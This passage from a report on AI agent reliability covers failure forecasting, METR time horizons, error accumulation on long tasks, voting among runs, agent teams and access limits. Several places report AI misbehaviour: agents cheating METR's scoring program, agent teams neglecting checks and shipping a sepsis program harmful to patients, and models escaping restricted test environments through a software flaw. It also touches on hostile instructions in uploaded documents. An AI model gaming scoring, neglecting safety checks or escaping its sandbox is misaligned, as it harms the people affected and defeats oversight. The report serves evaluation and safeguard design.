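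Later models differ widely in how often they guess. Zhou and colleagues divided the number of wrong answers by the combined number of wrong answers and non-answers, and Artificial Analysis uses nearly the same measure. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% and declined only about 6%. The spread among these models suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably make them guess often.

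### Forecasting from outside the system

A separate program can forecast failure without relying on the agent to report its uncertainty honestly or on a person's patience. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats forecasting as a different problem from the task itself. In its example of six self-driving cars, the forecaster has to predict whether a particular trip will go well, while the car has to work out how to drive.

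Someone who knows only that each car has an average performance of 62.5% would, like Agent A, make the same forecast for every trip. If every trip either succeeded or failed, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.23 for all six cars. Someone who also knows the route and the weather can forecast much better for the four cars whose performance depends on bends, fog or both, but not for the two that follow no simple pattern.

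The framework turns such forecasts into a rule for when to use a system. It defines the validity envelope as the largest set of cases in which average performance stays above one chosen limit and average forecasting error stays below another. For the car that struggles on winding roads, the envelope might contain all trips on fairly straight ones. Stricter limits make using the car safer but allow fewer trips.

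Forecasting failure before the system starts work avoids runs that would probably fail. Errors are usually easier to spot afterwards, when the forecast can take the system's output into account, but that is too late if the system has already acted. The airline could do both, by screening requests as they arrive and checking each decision before the agent pays.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of whether a model's failures can be predicted before it runs. Four versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, had to convert messy data into a standard format. The researchers trained a small program to predict the results from features of each task and of the model, then compared its forecasts with the models' own confidence. For the largest version, the model's confidence was somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 (lower is better). But getting that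 confidence required running the model on every task, while the small program could reject a task beforehand.

The researchers then rejected every task to which the program gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Of every 1,000 answers, 552 had been right and 448 wrong. After the rejections, about 544 right answers and 242 wrong ones remained, so the success rate rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. That is a large gain for a very cautious rule, although nearly a third of the remaining answers were wrong.

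A useful forecast may need only a few facts about each task. In a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena, forecasts based on each agent's average success rate had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better). Adding the reward's size, its distance and a measure of its position reduced the score to 0.154, and using every recorded feature reduced it only to 0.148.

The airline could build a similar predictor from its own test results, recording each request's fare type, number of passengers and message length. If the tests included group bookings, a simple program would soon detect a weakness on them, but it might be useless for a new type of request.

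### ADeLe: comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is an attempt to make forecasts that carry over to new types of task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by what it requires instead of by its subject or wording.

They begin with 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and picking out relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate percentage measures how hard it is to guess the right answer, because guessing works more often on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

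GPT-4o, a language model, rates each question on every scale by following written instructions with examples. A typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, has a level of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning. Some questions in OlymMATH Hard, a much harder benchmark, reach 4 or 5. The team used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and settled on levels together, which GPT-4o's ratings closely matched.

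The researchers next measured the abilities of 15 language models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, by running them on all the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level, fitted a smooth curve and used it to estimate the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3. The model would also fail some easier questions.

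The 18 scores form an ability profile, which can help explain results that seem contradictory. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. Its ability scores were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning, far above what GSM8K requires but close to what OlymMATH Hard requires.

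To forecast individual results, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest, a program that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. It learns from the model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands tend to lead to failure. When a new question arrives, GPT-4o rates its demands. The predictor then uses the 18 levels and the guessing percentage to estimate the probability that its model will succeed, without needing to run that model.

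### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers compared this predictor with two others that used the text of the question directly. One represented the words as lists of numbers that reflect their typical use, known as embeddings. The other was a Llama model with extra training to forecast success. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate models:

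| Test questions | ADeLe: AUROC / ECE | Embeddings: AUROC / ECE | Trained Llama: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe separated successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model, but it was better calibrated and needed far less computation. Training one of its predictors took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the Llama model. On unfamiliar tasks, ADeLe did separate successes from failures better. The forecasts from embeddings were slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because they relied on word patterns that didn't carry over.

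Using the model's average score as the forecast for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5, as it did for Agent A. ADeLe does clearly better, even on new benchmarks.

The averages hide large differences between models. In an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, a stronger reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers think one reason is that the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scales will need harder levels and questions to remain useful.

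Microsoft was one of the organisations involved, and its summary, *ADeLe*, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct forecasts.

Even a forecast with a good AUROC misses many failures when failures are rare. Suppose the airline's agent fails on one request in 1,000, and the risk scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. If staff handled the riskiest tenth of requests themselves, they would catch about 55% of failures with an AUROC of 0.84, or 37% with an AUROC of 0.75. With the higher AUROC, the failure rate on the remaining requests would fall to about one in 2,000. Halving the failure rate is valuable, but the airline could not rely on the forecast alone to meet a target of one severe failure in 100,000.

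### What the forecasts miss in agents

ADeLe's results come from text questions, most of which call for a single answer. Zhou and colleagues note that few of their benchmarks tested how models interact with changing surroundings or adapt their decisions, and that open-ended tasks for agents may need better grading methods. The scales also leave out most of navigation and don't cover images or robots.

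Agents are harder to forecast because they can fail for reasons that aren't visible when a request arrives. An agent handling a simple refund request can still fail if the payment system times out, the customer changes their mind or an uploaded document contains hostile instructions. Two identical requests would get the same forecast, but one might take three steps and the other thirty.

The airline could add features describing the agent's surroundings, such as how many tools the job requires and how often each tool has failed that week. It could also repeat the forecast during the run, using the steps so far, and pass the case to staff if the risk rises. This forecast has to be ready before the agent takes any step that staff cannot undo, such as sending the money.

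## Allowing for long tasks, where small error rates add up

A refund takes an agent only a few steps, but many jobs that companies want to hand over take dozens or hundreds. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, so an error rate that looks harmless for one step can make the whole job unreliable.

### When every step has to go right

Suppose the airline asks its agent to rebook a tour group after a cancelled flight, which takes 100 steps, such as finding seats, changing names and reissuing tickets. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the job fails when any step fails, the agent completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, its chance of completing the rebooking is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

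| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish the group booking 99% of the time, the agent can afford only one error in about 10,000 steps.

The calculation changes if the agent can notice and fix its mistakes. Suppose it still gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent completes the job 90% of the time. But rechecking can also introduce errors. If the agent breaks one correct step in 200 while looking for mistakes, lasting errors rise to about 0.6% of steps, and the success rate drops to 55%.

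If an error can be repaired, the agent has to notice it before later steps depend on it. When an agent books a flight, for example, a misspelt name is easy to correct before the ticket is issued and much harder once the passenger is at the gate. External checks between steps can also stop errors from spreading, as can running the agent several times and using the most common answer.

### How small gains per step lengthen tasks

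The same arithmetic means that a small improvement per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. With independent steps and no repairs, the number of steps an agent completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slow while the length of tasks that models can finish is growing quickly. The argument is also one reason to expect models to become more reliable as they become more capable.

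One experiment tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. Each model had a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model already had the plan and all the information it needed, so any failure was a failure of execution. Among Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

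Accuracy on each turn also fell as the job went on. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more new mistakes when the record already contained some. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. GPT-5, which reasons this way, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

This effect matters for jobs in which the agent is supposed to recover from its errors. An uncorrected mistake early in the group booking would make further mistakes more likely, so the airline might do better to restart the job from the last correct step than to let the agent continue with the mistake in its record. The effect does not change the chance of success on a job that one error ruins, because an agent that has not yet failed has no errors in its record.

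Looking up and adding numbers repeats one simple operation, but the steps of a real job differ in difficulty, and average accuracy can hide that. An agent that handles 99 steps of the group booking perfectly but always gets the infant's ticket wrong averages 99% accuracy per step and never completes the job.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which most current claims about long tasks rely on. Counting steps instead is awkward because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten.

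METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task about six times and scores the results automatically. Staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

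ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how steeply its success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, and is always shorter. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

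A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a company could share them among 1,000 people. By this measure, the airline's 100,000 refunds a year are all short tasks, while rebooking one tour group may be a long task if each change affects the others.

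Success near the 50% horizon also depends partly on the particular task, rather than on chance alone. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore consistent, so a deployer may be able to work around them.

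### The November 2026 update

METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its original set had too few long tasks, so it added harder ones. In the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be about seven hours.

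Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, after rating every model clearly below it a year earlier.

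METR included too few judgement tasks to support a trend. Such tasks are still relevant to the airline, because a program can check whether a ticket has the right date but not whether an agent handled a bereaved customer sensibly. The 27-hour figure applies only to work that a program can check.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Few companies would deploy an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task it can complete at a much higher success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in 100 had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

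The alternative is to extrapolate, and the answer then depends on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed the simplest one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the idea of a hazard rate from the statistics of survival. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success decays like a radioactive substance:

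success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

T₅₀, the 50% horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a 700th.

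Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps which must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

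In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. It adds one number, the shape parameter k:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every agent, with values clustering around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the finding within two weeks. He writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that adding k would always improve the fit, but that finding k significantly below 1 for every agent persuaded him. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, while k hardly changed.

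A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. For a fixed 50% horizon, however, it also means that more of the failures come early, so short tasks are riskier than a constant hazard would suggest. The table shows how long a task an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could complete at other success rates:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
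| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row comes from multiplying ten hours by (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k). The ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.00086.

If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued and the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would reach ten hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant hazard. Under the Weibull curve, the lag would be about three years.

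METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. For the agent in the table, that would be roughly ten minutes instead of half a minute. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data lie, and separate at the ends, so the available data don't settle the 99% horizon, which is the figure most deployments need. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

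The Weibull curve also gives implausible results at the extreme. With the human value of k, a person with a ten-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is a reason to doubt the 31-second figure as well.

### Why the hazard appears to fall

The hazard may fall because an agent that has got through the start of a task has probably understood it, and so is less likely to fail later. It may also fall because agents recover from some mistakes. But as Ord pointed out in his first paper, the hazard could appear to fall even if neither of these is happening, because the data mix easy and hard tasks.

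Suppose half of the airline's group bookings are simple and half are complicated, and the agent fails on 0.1% of steps in the simple ones and 1.9% in the complicated ones. The average hazard at the first step is 1%. By step 100, the agent has already failed on most of the complicated bookings, so 86% of the jobs still going are simple, and the average hazard has dropped to about 0.35%. The hazard for each kind of booking is constant, so the average fell only because the mix changed.

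The same effect could explain part of the difference between agents and people. METR's human results pool people with different levels of skill, and the less skilled ones drop out first. A low k for people is therefore only weak evidence that individuals are better than agents at correcting their own mistakes.

METR's data don't distinguish between these explanations, because they record whether an agent completed each task but not when a failed run went wrong. Ord and Hamilton both infer the hazard by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. The airline could measure the hazard directly by recording when the first lasting error occurs in each group booking and analysing simple and complicated bookings separately.

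The distinction affects what the airline can safely hand over to the agent. If the hazard falls because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, the 31-second figure is an average across them and sets no limit for any particular job. The agent might complete simple group bookings 99.9% of the time, even if they would take a person an hour. About 3,000 such bookings without a failure would be much better evidence of this than any extrapolation from METR's software tasks.

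### Statistical critiques of the horizons

The horizons depend on how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship, and estimated each task's difficulty from how well the models did on it.

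Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on tasks held out from the fitting better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures used. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are well behind today's best.

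Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of a task end the same way more often than METR's curve implies. If the curve gave the true chance of success for each task, an agent would get the same outcome on every run for about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. This fits the pattern METR saw in GPT-5 and supports the idea that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

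These results don't overturn the upward trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted into human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's. Their criticism concerns the conversion into hours, which could fail again for longer tasks because nobody knows whether the relationship between time and difficulty stays regular beyond about 30 hours.

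Human times are also imprecise. In the original task set, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In the new one, according to Faisal, most human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this affects the original analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into anything from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

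The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because METR would then underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Horizon estimates have the widest margins of error for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to make those models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally but regards the result as evidence that capabilities grew faster than she had forecast.

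### Benchmark horizons and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most office work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that agents' time horizons are far shorter in real work than on benchmarks. He compares benchmark horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he calculates, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

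OpenAI's side of the comparison comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on tasks that its researchers delegated to agents. The company counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
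|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 16-minute horizon is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data, though it is not OpenAI's own finding. A METR-style curve fitted to the two October results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a success rate of 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. On the benchmark, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of tasks lasting 2.8 hours, roughly twice the rate that OpenAI observed.

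Naam's benchmark figures are also plausible for this comparison. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons rather than using METR's measurements directly. Multiplying his ratios by the real-work figures gives 80% horizons of about nine and six hours, close to the seven hours suggested by METR's November results. His larger ratio of 133 for OpenAI is harder to accept because it relies on a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, whereas METR's new tests put the best public models at about that length with only 50% success.

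At a 50% success rate, the gap is smaller, about 12-fold. It is larger at 80% because success in real work falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter before success reaches 80%. This also makes Naam's figure of 16 minutes fragile. It lies far outside the two-to-eight-hour range used in the calculation, and a small change in either success rate would move it considerably.

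Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in five was impossible whatever its length, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. The benchmark horizon would still be roughly ten times as long.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR times people who are new to the project, and a researcher who already knows the code might finish the same work much sooner. A task that takes OpenAI's staff two hours could therefore count as much longer on METR's scale. Researchers may also give an agent a vague request because they expect to correct it later, and OpenAI's measure would count that as a failure.

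The trend at OpenAI is less discouraging than Naam's title suggests, at least for the 50% horizon. By the same rough calculation, that horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed and that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain all of either increase.

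In September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can give a quite different impression from a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, but the two are compatible, because an agent can complete some very long tasks while failing most of the shorter ones. A company that read this statement about capability as a promise of reliability would be disappointed.

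Other evidence points to a gap but doesn't measure its size. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual jobs at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

The kind of work may matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A single time horizon averages over such differences. Before the airline gives its agent a two-hour job, it should measure success on that kind of job, using the instructions its staff would really write, and count every run in which someone had to step in.

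## Adding safeguards, releasing in stages and watching for failures

If the airline's tests show that the agent fails too often, the airline has options other than waiting for a better model. It can compare several runs before acting on any of them, restrict what the agent can do, have staff approve some decisions, and deploy the agent gradually. Each method helps with only some kinds of failure.

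### Taking a vote among several runs

Suppose the agent has to decide whether to pay or refuse each refund, and it decides correctly 90% of the time. The airline could run it three times on every request and follow the majority. If the runs are independent, the majority is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Errors fall from 10% to 2.8%, for three times the running cost. But if all three runs rely on last year's fare rules, they make the same mistakes together, and the vote is right only 90% of the time. Most real systems probably fall between these extremes:

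| How errors fall | One run | Majority of three | Majority of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 97.2% | Almost 100% |
| Half are shared: 5% of requests go wrong on every run | 90% | 94.2% | 95% |
| All are shared | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The airline can find out how often its agent's errors are shared between runs by running 1,000 test requests twice and counting those that go wrong both times. The count would be about 10 if errors are independent, 53 if half are shared and 100 if all are.

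Majority voting makes a weak agent less accurate. If each of three independent runs is right 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 35% of the time.

The airline could also let the agent act only when all three runs agree, and send the rest to staff. If the runs' errors are independent, staff would take 27% of requests, and one in 730 of the agent's decisions would be wrong. That rises to one in 17 if half the errors are shared. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that a decision is right only when the runs have different weaknesses. Using models from different developers may help, although separate teams of programmers still made many of the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

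The vote also has to come before any action, because otherwise each of the airline's three runs could send the customer a refund. A program must also be able to compare the answers, which is easy for a refund of $214 but hard for a letter of apology.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 errors.

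The team split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, they gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and prompted it to return the next move and the new position. No call included the full history, so earlier answers could not build up in the model's input as they do when one agent works through a long job alone.

For each move, the team kept collecting answers until one of them led every other by three votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins with a lead of k votes is then

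1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (the first answer wins) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times rarer, so a job 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

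This calculation assumes independent errors, but Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves were unusually error-prone for no obvious reason. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the team repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than expected by chance.

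With these rules, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, solved the puzzle without error. Three votes settled most moves, though one took 18 rounds.

The experiment shows that a long job can succeed even if each step has a small error rate. But the puzzle is close to ideal for the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and nothing changed between steps. The team acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code could also have solved it. In the airline's group booking, by contrast, the number of steps is unknown at the start, other customers buy seats while the agent works, and there may be several reasonable ways to seat a family.

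The method also depends on keeping each step small. If a single call handled 100 moves with 99% accuracy on each, most answers would contain an error, as with the 100-step group booking, and the errors would be in different places. The team calculated that the cost of reaching a decision rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. They had promising early results with a version that divides up the problem itself, but only for multiplying large numbers.

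### Why agents in teams check less

Dividing a job among agents can create a new kind of failure, because each agent may focus only on its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a perfect program would have had to spend an average of about $1,445 per test patient to catch 95% of cases, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

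With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the job was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent therefore don't show how a team of the same agents will behave, and a team's results on one job are little help in predicting its results on another.

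To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the records of each run. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The model that read the records was given the outcome of each run, which may have made the link look stronger, although it had to quote evidence for each judgement. The link was weaker on the news job.

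Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, whether the work was reviewed by fellow programmers, the manager or separate reviewers. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems didn't reliably help either. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, letting it change any part of that system, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these measures closed most or all of the gap on both jobs for nearly every model.

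All five models were Claude models, and the researchers gave them conflicting goals, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary work. The result is still a reason for caution if the airline has one agent read the request, another apply the fare rules and a third issue the refund. The airline should test the three together and make one of them responsible for ensuring that the customer gets the right refund.

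### Limiting what the agent can do

Voting and better teamwork make failures less frequent, while limits on an agent's actions reduce the severity of those that still happen, including ones nobody foresaw.

The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The airline's agent needs to look up one customer's booking and refund the card that paid for it, but it doesn't need to change bank details, export passenger lists or delete bookings. If the payment system rejects every refund to a new account, an attacker who takes full control of the agent still can't send themselves the money, unless they made the booking.

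The airline should also make the agent's actions reversible where it can. It might hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it, so that staff can cancel a mistake. This doesn't work for everything, because nobody can take back passport details once a stranger has read them. The only safe way to protect that kind of information is to give the agent no access to it.

A spending cap limits how much damage a fault can do before someone notices. The airline gets 100,000 refund requests a year, or about 274 a day. If the average request is for $200, the agent could pay out about $55,000 on a day when it approved everything. A daily cap of $60,000 would stop a fault that pays the same refunds over and over, but not a fraudster who takes $500 every day. The airline needs a separate cap on each customer to limit that kind of fraud.

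These limits do not prevent mistakes within the agent's permissions. An agent allowed to refuse refunds can refuse valid ones, whatever the cap. Restrictions can also have gaps. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases that summer in which models escaped restricted test environments, including one in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The airline should therefore test whether the limits hold, for instance by trying to make the agent's account pay a stranger.

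Developers can tightly limit an agent's authority without scripting every step. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step its AI agents take. Lyft reasons that a detailed script can prevent an agent from handling situations the developers didn't expect.

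### When a person has to approve

Requiring staff approval is only as effective as the checks that staff make. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. People in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues often treated language models' answers this way.

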